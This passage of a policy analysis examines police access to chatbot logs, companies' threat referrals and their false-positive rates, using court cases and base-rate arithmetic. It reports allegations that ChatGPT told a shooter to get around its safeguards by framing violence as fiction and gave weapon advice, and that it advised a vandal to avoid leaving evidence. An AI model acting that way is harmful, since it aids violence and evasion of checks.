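*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how a reporting system can have this effect. AOL's software stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of the four attachments matched a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email and all the attachments to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened and viewed everything. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Center counted as a government body, largely because of the special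 powers and duties Congress had given it. Because the analyst had looked at more than the one attachment AOL's software had checked, the government had carried out a search of its own.

*Ackerman* concerned the body that received the report, not the company that sent it. Federal appeals courts have generally held that internet companies don't become government agents just because they must report the child abuse material they find, as long as they search for it voluntarily. The "no duty to monitor" clause in the US statute is therefore important, because without it defendants could argue that the company searched their files on the government's orders.

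A law on violent threats could include the same clause, but companies could then avoid the duty by not scanning conversations. OpenAI, which does scan them, would have to report what it found, while a rival that ran no safety checks would have nothing to report. Congress could close that gap only by requiring companies to scan, which creates the constitutional problem. Banks avoid the problem because the third-party doctrine covers their customers' records. After *Chatrie*, the Court seems unlikely to treat chat logs the same way.

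Even encouragement from the government might be enough to turn a company's search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to do so in other cases. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared. An American version of Bill C-34's guidelines, backed by the threat of a binding duty later, could be treated the same way. The Court still upheld the railway tests, because railway safety was a need beyond ordinary law enforcement. The government could make the same argument about preventing mass shootings, but a programme that sends its results straight to the police would be harder to defend.

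The triage body would raise the same search problem as *Ackerman*. If Congress created an agency to read reported conversations, its assessors would be government employees, and reading anything the company's staff had not read could be a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. A reporting law with a short deadline would create this problem repeatedly by pushing companies to forward conversations that only software had checked. Having trained staff read each conversation before it leaves the company, as OpenAI says it does, protects any later prosecution as well as the user.

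If a court did find an unlawful search, prosecutors usually couldn't use the evidence. Police could still have used the warning to protect a school, but prosecutors might be unable to convict the person police had stopped, particularly if the chats were the main evidence of a plan. Ackerman won his argument about the search, but a later ruling still allowed the evidence because the Center had acted in good faith. Good faith would probably also save the first prosecutions under a scanning law, since the Supreme Court lets officers rely on a statute until a court strikes it down, but prosecutors couldn't count on it after that.

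## What chat logs reveal that search records do not

People have typed their worries into search engines for decades, and Google has faced little pressure to report those searches to the police. The case for special rules on chatbots depends on a chat log revealing more than a list of searches does. If it doesn't, the rules for search histories would probably be enough for chats too.

### One worry, recorded twice

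Suppose a man driving home from a wedding feels a thump on a dark road and doesn't stop. In the morning he searches for "hit and run reservoir road last night", "dent in bumper deer or person" and "how long does alcohol stay in blood".

Suppose he opens a chatbot instead. He writes that he felt a thump near the reservoir at about one in the morning, kept driving and now feels sick. The chatbot asks whether he saw what he hit. He replies that he didn't, that it was probably a deer and that he'd had four glasses of wine, and he attaches a photo of the bumper. The chatbot points out what look like coarse hairs in the grille, which would fit a deer, but urges him to call the police in case a person is lying there injured. He says he can't because he would lose his nursing licence, and his wife has already threatened to leave him over his drinking. When the chatbot explains that leaving an injured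 person at the roadside is a serious crime, he answers, "I know, I just left him there." The chatbot asks whether he remembers seeing someone. He says no, he hasn't slept and keeps picturing it, and he asks whether he could drive back and look. The chatbot tells him to call the police first.

That is ten turns, five on each side. A detective who obtained one record or the other could infer the following.

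| Question | Three searches | Ten-turn conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was he driving? | Perhaps; a witness or a victim's relative might search for the same things | Yes, by his own account |
| Where and when? | A road and a night | Near the reservoir, about 1 a.m. |
| Had he been drinking? | Possibly | Four glasses of wine |
| What did he hit? | No idea | Probably a deer, judging by the photo |
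| Does he think he hurt someone? | He considered it | One message suggests that he knows he did; his next one denies it |
| Why hasn't he called the police? | Nothing to go on | His licence and his marriage |
| What else does the detective learn? | Very little | His job, his drinking problem, his wife's threat to leave |

The conversation is much better evidence than the searches, and it may help the nurse more than it hurts him. The searches suggest that a drunk driver killed somebody, while the photo suggests he hit a deer. Read alone, his message about leaving "him" there sounds like a confession, but he wrote it only after the chatbot had mentioned an injured person.

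### What the extra text contains

A search engine works with keywords alone, but a chatbot gives better answers to people who explain their situation, so they do, often including why they are asking. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that an expert witness defending the manufacturer 3M, in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, told ChatGPT to show that the company was 0% at fault. A search for the causes of industrial explosions would not have revealed that the expert started from that conclusion.

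In a chat log, the reader can usually see what the user is replying to, so follow-up questions show how they responded to an answer. A search history also contains sequences of queries, but the reader has to guess whether one led to the next. Users also tend to tell a chatbot how they feel, partly in response to its questions.

People upload contracts, medical letters and screenshots of other people's messages, so police who get a chat log also get material about people who never used the chatbot. A search company may keep years of queries, but a chatbot with memory also stores conclusions its software has drawn about the user, perhaps from a joke or a draft of a short story. An officer could easily mistake one of these for something the user had stated as fact.

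A chat log also preserves what the user read. A search record shows the question and perhaps which links the person opened, but not what they read there. In the vandalism case where a suspect let officers look through his phone, the police transcript includes advice ChatGPT gave him after he had damaged 17 vehicles, according to Tech Times UK's *Don't Admit Anything* (2026). It told him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence, which probably embarrasses OpenAI more than it incriminates him. He pleaded guilty and got probation.

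These differences are shrinking. Google's AI Mode answers in paragraphs and takes follow-up questions, so some search histories already look like chat logs. A legal rule should probably depend on what the text is like, not on whether the company calls its product a search engine.

### What people disclose

Researchers have studied real chat logs, either with users' consent or with automated tools that keep the text from human readers. *Trust No Bot* (2024) used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers keep the text. It found personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses, in 48% of conversations about translation and 16% of those about editing code. The translation figure is plausible because people often translate whole letters or emails. The study also found that software that looks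 for names and numbers misses much sensitive material, including detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use.

WildChat users knew that researchers would keep their conversations, so they may have held back more than people do on a private account. They were also an unusual group that sought out a free research tool, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary users.

The companies' own studies are much larger and suggest that people confide in chatbots less often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million sampled conversations from consumer accounts. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Most people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*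 (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were mainly emotional or personal.

Users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1.9% comes to nearly 50 million messages a day about people's relationships and inner lives. The categories also undercount personal disclosures. A request for help with a letter to a landlord about late rent is counted under writing, but the letter may explain that the tenant lost his job because of his drinking. An account holds both routine and intimate messages, so a demand for everything in it gets both.

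A reader can also learn things that the user never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer eight attributes, including location, income, age and occupation, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, matched labels assigned by people 85% of the time with its first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. In one example, a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne. The models could still guess attributes after standard anonymisation software had removed names and places.

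GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models would probably score at least as well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues went further and tried to identify who wrote pseudonymous text. In their best test, a system built on language models found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of its guesses were correct. The best older method found almost none.

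Both studies used mostly public posts, which people write for strangers to see. Chat logs probably reveal more, because people write them without an audience in mind. Removing the names from a log therefore does little to hide users' identities from police. An agency could also run a model over thousands of conversations and get a profile of each user without an officer reading any of the conversations.

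### Search histories were already intimate

The best reply to this argument is that search records are already revealing enough. In August 2006 AOL, then a large internet provider, published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its customers had made over three months. AOL released them to help researchers and replaced the customers' names with numbers. Within days, the New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) identified one customer as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname, as well as for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". "My goodness, it's my whole personal life," she told the reporters.

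So a few months of short queries, with no explanations, were enough to find a person and expose her. If chats need a warrant because they are intimate, so do searches, and the Colorado Supreme Court was right to tell judges to examine keyword warrants strictly.

But the AOL data also shows the limits of a search record. Arnold had looked up hand tremors and bipolar disorder, and a reader would have concluded that she was ill. She explained that she often researched medical conditions for worried friends. In a chat, she would probably have mentioned the friend in the first line. Another AOL customer searched for "how to kill your wife" and for pictures of dead people. That customer could have been a murderer, a crime novelist or someone with morbid tastes, and nobody could tell which from the queries alone.

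This ambiguity helps explain why companies came under pressure to report chats but not searches. A reviewer looking only at that AOL customer's queries could hardly say they met OpenAI's threshold. A reviewer can make that judgment when a user gives the chatbot a name, a reason and a date.

### The Palisades fire

The Palisades fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting a smaller fire on a hillside just after midnight on New Year's Day. That fire smouldered underground for a week until high winds revived it. Phone location data and cameras showed that Rinderknecht was on the hill, and his lawyers didn't dispute this, but they denied that he lit anything. His chats mattered mostly as evidence of his state of mind.

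ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), sworn by an agent of the federal bureau that investigates arson, allows a comparison between chat logs and other records. According to Google's records, Rinderknecht had listened to one bitter French song nine times in four days and had watched its video, in which the singer sets things alight, three times. The play counts are suggestive, but they don't show what he thought of the song. In August 2024 he had written to a relative that he had burned his Bible. Two months later he told ChatGPT the same thing and added what he hadn't told the relative, that it "felt amazing" and that he felt "so liberated".

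In the most quoted exchange, Rinderknecht typed a question into ChatGPT while he was on the phone to 911, asking whether you are at fault if a fire starts because of your cigarettes. The reply began with "Yes". The question could be a smoker's panic after an accident. The agent read it as a planted excuse, because Rinderknecht was recording his phone's screen at the time and investigators had concluded that the fire grew too fast for a cigarette to have started it. The exchange alone doesn't settle which reading is right, and the same words in a Google search would have been just as ambiguous.

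At the trial in June 2026, the lead agent testified that he had reviewed more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT, which he called a "diary". *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that, by the agent's account, the complaints about wealth and climate change intensified through 2024. Rinderknecht also asked why he was so angry all the time and wrote that his loneliness made him anxious. He repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames and floods, and swore at ChatGPT when it objected that they were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). A search engine would have returned pictures without objecting, so search records would not have shown how he reacted to a refusal.

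The defence easily countered the search evidence. Rinderknecht had looked up Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health-insurance chief executive, but the agent agreed that he saw no connection between googling Mangione and being an arsonist. The chats were harder to dismiss. The agent testified that Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT for the address of the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash and had written that he was going to kill him. He also asked about security cameras and whether there were children at home. Luciano-Adams dates these prompts to the summer of 2025, months after the fire, so they are weak evidence of why he might have started it, but they do look like the sort of conversation that referrals are meant for.

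Judge Anne Hwang told the jurors that the chats and searches were evidence only of the defendant's motive, state of mind or intent, not that he had lit the fire. Investigators had found no accelerant, no witness who identified him and no confession, according to ABC7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror told a local station that the ChatGPT logs didn't prove anything. TechSpot (2026) reported that she talked to the bot all the time herself and was angry that prosecutors had presented his use of it as a character flaw.

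A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht on both arson counts on 20 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). Sentencing is due in March 2027, and each count carries at least five years. Eastman (2026), in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, writing for a conservative legal blog, reports that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence, so the conviction doesn't show that the chats persuaded them. The chats gave prosecutors a motive in his own words but couldn't show who lit the fire, which was what the first jury doubted.

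### The Seoul drug deaths

The chat mattered much more in the Seoul case, where the dispute was about what the defendant knew. On 27 August 2026, a court sentenced a 20-year-old woman to life in prison for killing two men with drinks containing benzodiazepine, a sedative, and injuring three others, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). She said she had only wanted to put the men to sleep so that they wouldn't touch her.

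Police first booked the defendant in South Korea's Gangbuk motel killings for offences that included aggravated injury. They raised the charge to murder after finding that she had asked an AI system whether someone could die from taking sleeping pills after drinking, according to the Korean news story *'강북 모텔 연쇄 살인' 김소영, 무기징역 선고* (Kim, 2026). The judges inferred an intent to injure from her questions to ChatGPT about overdoses, and found that she had foreseen the deaths and accepted them. They acknowledged that she may not have known the risk at first, but held that she learned of it from ChatGPT and other platforms.

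A search history would have contained the question too, but the question alone proves little, because plenty of people who take sleeping pills wonder about mixing them with alcohol. A chat log also contains the answer. If she had used only a search engine, prosecutors would have had to show which pages she opened and how much of them she read, whereas a chatbot's reply appears directly under the question. The court also relied on messages in KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, to reject her claim that the men had tried to assault her.

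In both cases, police could use the chats after the crime without a company having volunteered anything beforehand. That fits the court-order rule well, since after a death there is normally time to go to a judge. The Seoul case is more troubling, though, because prosecutors said the woman kept offending while police were already investigating her. Reading her chats sooner might have saved someone, and a faster warrant could have made that possible. A referral from the company probably wouldn't have helped, because a question about mixing pills and alcohol looks like ordinary caution, and a reviewer who reported everyone who asked it would overwhelm the police.

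### Better evidence that is harder to read

The features that make a chat log good evidence also make disclosing it more intrusive. Investigators in Los Angeles had judges' approval, in the form of more than 40 warrants, but the instruction limiting what the chats could prove came only after agents had read thousands of them and described them in open court. An innocent defendant would have lost the same privacy. Luciano-Adams saw Rinderknecht quietly drying his eyes as the agent described the chats.

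The extra text in a chat log often makes the user's meaning clearer, as it would have for Thelma Arnold's friends, but not always. People use chatbots to write fiction, play roles and let off steam, and all three produce sentences that look like confessions. The complaint against Rinderknecht cites, as support for the claim that he acted maliciously, a prompt for a painting with a burning forest on the far left, a crowd fleeing towards a giant gate, and rich people laughing behind it. The prompt looks like a fantasy when read alongside a real fire, but otherwise it describes a fairly conventional protest picture about inequality. Search records seldom pose this problem because people rarely type a paragraph of fiction into a search box.

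A chat log may also contain claims that the chatbot suggested to the user. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and were then questioned about it in different ways, sometimes misleadingly. People questioned by a chatbot built on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no such interview. This chatbot was designed to affirm people's answers, including wrong ones, so an ordinary assistant would presumably do less damage. But commercial chatbots are known for agreeing with their users, and a person who has spent weeks with one that accepts his account of being persecuted may end up stating it more strongly than he did at first.

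A reader can only detect this by seeing both sides of the conversation. The meaning of the invented nurse's "I just left him there" depends on whether the reader can see the chatbot's previous message. So it matters that investigators in Brazil reportedly received only the user's prompts, and it matters under every rule who picks the excerpt.

The emergency exception covers only messages about the emergency, so a careful employee might send police just the one alarming message. That protects the user's privacy but makes police more likely to misread the message. A reasonable middle course would be to disclose the whole conversation in which the message appears, including the AI's replies, and nothing from other conversations unless a judge approves it. Police would then miss patterns that build up over months, such as a user's growing anger over a grievance, which is sometimes the only sign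 that a threat is serious.

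## Whether reviewers can tell a real threat from talk

To report dangerous users, a company has to work out which users are dangerous. OpenAI's reviewers tried to judge whether the Tumbler Ridge user was dangerous in June 2025, eight months before she killed eight people.

### Tumbler Ridge

An automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers found that she had broken OpenAI's rules. The company closed the account but, according to O'Leary, did not refer her to law enforcement because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The victims' families allege that executives overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police.

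The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Two died at a home in the town, and five others were pupils at the secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI found her second account after the attack and gave it to the police. Until then, apparently, no reviewer had considered what she wrote there in light of the earlier ban.

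Press accounts of what she wrote are thinly sourced. In September 2026 the US magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had explained to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Mother Jones did not disclose its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a later media report, which alleges that ChatGPT helped her with 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies.

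If these accounts are right, they help explain why the reviewers' job is hard, since the logs of a user who has learned to call everything a story will read like fiction. Joveski also dates the fantasies to the months before the shooting, so some or all of them may come from after the ban, and the reviewers in June 2025 would not have seen those. The logs that the California judge has ordered released should help settle this.

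The RCMP already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns. After the attack, it said officers had been to the family's home several times. They had seized guns there about two years earlier and returned them when the lawful owner applied to have them back.

A call in June 2025 would therefore have gone to a police force that had already taken guns out of that house once. But the police had seen the household, and the guns were still returned. A report of violent chats with no target or date might not have changed anyone's mind, and any police response would have had to remain effective for eight months.

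OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same account today is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because anyone drafting criteria after a massacre will make sure that the killer meets them. A more useful test would be how many other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in mid-2025 also meet the new criteria, and what became of the people behind them. The new criteria look excellent if 20 accounts meet them, but if 5,000 do, almost all of those people have presumably hurt nobody, and the police would have had to find the killer among them.

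### Two referrals that led to arrests

The man in the Florida case is Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. According to a police affidavit described in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), he repeatedly told ChatGPT from March 2026 about plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He wrote that he would wait by her car and shoot her when she came back from volleyball practice, and that he planned to harm himself. Police arrested him in May, after the FBI passed on OpenAI's report.

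Much of what made the threat credible was outside the chat. The woman had blocked Zhou on several platforms, and he had kept writing to her from other numbers. While she was inside her gym, he sent her a message containing only its name, according to The Daily Wire. A deputy who read the chat logs, which contained only Zhou's side, thought they showed rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts". That judgment was much easier for someone who also knew about the texts, and OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about them.

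Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but this may have been false. His lawyer says he owned no guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The article also reports that he promised in March to kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. If that date is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the local police heard of him.

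His plea deal covered three charges, including making written threats to kill, and spared him prison and a felony record. He must wear an electronic monitor for two of his eight years of probation and may not contact the woman or have guns. Prosecutors don't usually accept probation for a man they expect to commit murder, so they may have doubted that he would. His lawyer blames mental-health problems that have since improved. OpenAI was still right to report him, because he was stalking a real woman and she needed the police whether or not he would have shot her.

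The case in Brazil is harder to judge. In June 2026 police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farm worker over messages about killing his eight-year-old son, as Cruz (2026) reported in *Suspeito é preso por usar ChatGPT para planejar morte do filho*. OpenAI had contacted the FBI. The FBI then alerted Brazil's Justice Ministry, according to Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026). The police say he used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, wrote that he would hire a gunman, talked of attacking schools and churches, and had chosen 20 June as the date, according to Oliveira (2026). They arrested him on 19 June.

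If the police have the date right, the warning passed through two governments with a day to spare. Nobody else seems to have known about his chats, so this is the strongest publicly known example in favour of referrals.

But the published accounts differ on what he wanted. Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) gives the motive as avoiding child support. Waldvogel and De Vynck, relying on the BBC, say he wanted a hit man to kill both him and the boy, and a man who intends to die has little reason to worry about child support. The child was in danger in either case, but if the father was suicidal, he needed medical care at least as urgently as he needed to be locked up.

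The man denies guilt, and he spent 54 days in custody. If his lawyer is right that investigators saw only his prompts, they can't tell whether he brought up the gunman himself or was answering the chatbot's question. Signs that he had contacted a gunman or set money aside would be far stronger evidence of a real threat than anything in the chat.

### What the known cases leave out

Both men were arrested, and one was convicted, but neither arrest proves that a killing was prevented. Zhou might have gone on sending vile texts for years without doing anything worse. The farm worker might have gone to work on 20 June. Nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen, so a company can't count the attacks it has prevented, but it can count arrests, weapons found and threats that the police confirmed from other evidence.

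Mistaken referrals are even harder to see. If an officer visits a novelist, hears about the novel and leaves, no court file records the visit, and the novelist may be too embarrassed to mention it. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, and only a handful of publicly known criminal cases began with a company's report. Cases that reach a court are the ones in which the police thought the company was right, so judging referrals by them leaves out the mistaken ones.

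Some attackers also write too little for anyone to act on. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). About two hours earlier, according to Orlando Weekly, the accused student had asked ChatGPT, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" A politics student could have asked the same thing for an essay. The accused student had earlier written that God had abandoned him, which thousands of lonely or grieving people must write every day. The two messages are frightening together, but they were among more than 13,000 others going back to March 2024. Even a reviewer who connected them immediately would have had about two hours to convince the police.

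### One user in a million

The companies' error rates aren't public, so any calculation has to assume them. The following assumptions are deliberately generous to the software.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. An automated detector catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,190 people who are planning violence and about 1.2 million who are not, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

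Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they refer 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones to the police. They would refer about 1,130 planners and 12,000 other people. About 9% of the referrals would be real, so the police would visit ten or eleven people who weren't planning anything for each planner.

Before any screening, the odds that a given user is a planner are one to a million. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag a planner as a non-planner (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 990. Reviewers are 95 times as likely to keep a real case as a false one, which multiplies the odds by another 95. Together, the two steps multiply the odds by about 94,000. That is strong evidence, but it is less than a tenth of the million-fold increase needed to make a referral as likely to be right as wrong.

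The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,129 | 12,000 | 9% |
| Detector and reviewers miss no planners | 1,200 | 12,000 | 9% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning violence | 11,286 | 12,000 | 48% |
| One user in 10 million is planning violence | 113 | 12,000 | 1% |
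| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags | 1,129 | 60,000 | 2% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 1,129 | 1,200 | 48% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags but only 60% of real ones | 713 | 1,200 | 37% |

The share of real planners among reported users depends almost entirely on how often the system mistakes harmless people for planners. Cutting that error rate to a tenth of its value, at either stage, raises the share from 9% to about half. Catching every planner would hardly change the share, because there are so few of them.

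The last row is probably closer to what strict reviewers would achieve. Reviewers who dismiss nearly every ambiguous case will also dismiss some real threats, as may have happened at Tumbler Ridge. In that row the police get far fewer useless reports, but 487 of the 1,200 planners go unreported, compared with 71 under the starting assumptions. Without better information, a company that changes its threshold can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other.

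The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, which may be wrong. A convincing short story fools the software because it reads like a plan, and it may fool a person for the same reason. The false flags that reach reviewers are the ones that look most like threats, so dismissing 99% of them would be hard. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred people working full time for a year. If the software produced that many flags every week, OpenAI would need about 5,000 reviewers.

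How rare planned violence is depends on the kind of violence reviewers are looking for. The UN puts the worldwide murder rate at more than five per 100,000 people a year. Many killings are unplanned, but murders of partners and former partners are still far more common than school shootings. So before reviewers weigh any other evidence, a report about a man threatening his ex-girlfriend, as in the Zhou case, is much more likely to involve a real threat than a report about a teenager who is fascinated by massacres. Using a single threshold for "violence" hides that difference.

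In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 times the rate assumed here for violence. At that rate, about 60% of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct before any human review. Most of these users won't attempt suicide, but software should still be much better at finding them than at finding real threats of violence. That makes it odd that OpenAI's policy is to call the police mainly about violence.

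OpenAI actually made somewhat over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 13,000 in the first row. Its reviewers may dismiss far more than 99% of false flags, or its software may flag far fewer people. It is also possible that few people planning violence tell ChatGPT about it.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

Attackers often reveal their plans to someone else beforehand. Threat-assessment researchers, who study how to recognise people on the way to an attack, call this leakage. The US Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks by 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000. In *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), Vossekuil, Fein, Reddy and colleagues found that in 81% of the attacks at least one other person, usually a friend or classmate, knew that the attacker was thinking about it or planning it.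 Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly.

Adult attackers are less likely than minors to reveal their intentions beforehand. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018), by Silver, Simons and Craun for the FBI, found that 56% of 63 active shooters had leaked an intent to commit violence, compared with 88% of those aged 17 or younger. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (2021), by Peterson, Erickson, Knapp and colleagues, found that nearly half of 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the US from 1966 to 2019 had revealed their intentions. Those who were suicidal or had been in counselling were more likely to have done so, which the researchers took as a sign that leakage was often a cry for help.

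If only half of planners reveal anything, the detector can catch at most half of them, not 99%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the reviewers would refer about 560 planners and the same 12,000 other people, so fewer than 5% of the people referred would be planners.

Chatbots could raise or lower the leakage rate. They are available at any hour and don't look horrified, so people may tell them more than they would tell a friend. But users increasingly know that OpenAI reports threats, and someone carefully planning an attack can stay quiet or use a model that runs on a home computer.

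These studies all start with attackers and look backwards, so they show that many attackers talk first but not how many people who talk go on to attack. Even if half of all mass shooters had written about their plans online, a reviewer would learn very little from that about a stranger who writes something similar, unless the reviewer also knew how many people write such things and do nothing. A company with millions of flagged conversations could estimate that number better than any researcher has, if police told it what they found.

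The school findings do support referrals in another way. In 2002 the person who knew about a planned attack was usually a friend, who could tell a teacher. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may no longer tell the friend. If that happens often and the company never reports anything, schools would lose one of the main ways they have heard about planned attacks.

### Assessing a person instead of a message

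The Secret Service has long distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Fein and Vossekuil (1999), in *Assassination in the United States*, studied 83 people who had attacked American public figures or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Most people who write threatening letters never go near the target.

Threat assessors look at behaviour. They ask whether the person has a grievance against someone in particular, has tried to get a weapon, has visited the place they might attack or followed the intended victim, has recently lost a job or a relationship, and has anyone who can calm them down. They talk to the person and to people who know them.

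Reviewers can answer some of this from a chat log. Zhou's log included a grievance, a victim and a routine he had studied. It contained nothing from the victim and, if his lawyer is right, its information about guns was wrong.

Talking to the person is very effective at clearing up false alarms. Cornell, Sheras, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, tested a procedure in 35 Virginia schools. Staff investigated 188 threats by pupils and classed 70% as transient, meaning a joke or a flash of temper that an explanation or apology could resolve. School staff know their pupils and can talk to one the same morning. An OpenAI reviewer can't question a user, and if one tried, the user probably wouldn't answer honestly.

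Even trained assessors with good information are often wrong about individuals. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh, Doll and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients, whom professionals had assessed with structured questionnaires. Of those rated as moderate or high risk of violence, 41% went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk.

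That is a much better hit rate than 9%, but violence was common in those groups, and the assessors had case files. A reviewer who sees only text from ordinary users shouldn't be expected to come close. The comparison also helps OpenAI a little, because if experts with case files are wrong about more than half of the people they worry about, failing to predict one shooting is not in itself evidence of carelessness.

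Language models might do better than human reviewers, since they can read a user's whole history in seconds and apply the same criteria at any hour, but they would still lack facts that aren't in the text. Testing whether models can sort invented threats from invented jokes would reveal little about how well they judge real users, because whoever wrote the test would already have decided which messages were serious. A proper test needs real flagged conversations and the results of the police visits that followed.

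### False alarms in schools

American schools have run a smaller version of this system for years. Companies such as Gaggle sell software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying. Company staff usually review a flag before the school hears about it.

The Associated Press reported in *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025) that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that officials decided almost two-thirds were not real problems. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. So about a third of the alerts were worth having, far better than the 9% in the calculation. But besides violence, the software was looking for bullying, drugs and distress, which are common among teenagers. "Worth having"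 also means only that an adult thought the alert deserved attention.

The same article describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had been teasing her about her appearance. She replied with an offensive joke about killing people, and the software flagged it. Police arrested her the same morning. By her mother's account, they questioned and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then gave her eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have used the incident to teach her instead of involving the police.

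Gaggle correctly flagged the girl's message as a threat, and a person reading it without the rest of the conversation could reasonably have passed it on. The harm came afterwards, when adults relied on the alert instead of asking her what she meant. They had all the advantages that OpenAI's reviewers lack, including being able to talk to her in person, and didn't use them.

The Associated Press found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental-health law. Some of those children may be alive as a result, and others may have learned never to write down how they feel, but we can't tell from the figures how many are in each group.

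Whether a 9% hit rate is acceptable therefore depends on how the police respond to a referral. Few people would object if an officer phoned ten harmless users to reach one who was planning a murder, but sending armed officers to all eleven homes at dawn would be indefensible and would sooner or later get somebody killed. A company can influence the response by telling the police what its reviewers couldn't check, such as whether the user has a gun or whether the named victim exists.

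## What the companies' published figures show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts that show roughly how often governments ask for users' data and how often they get it. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also given one figure for its referrals to police. It hasn't said what came of those referrals, so nobody outside the company and the police can calculate how many were false alarms.

### Government requests

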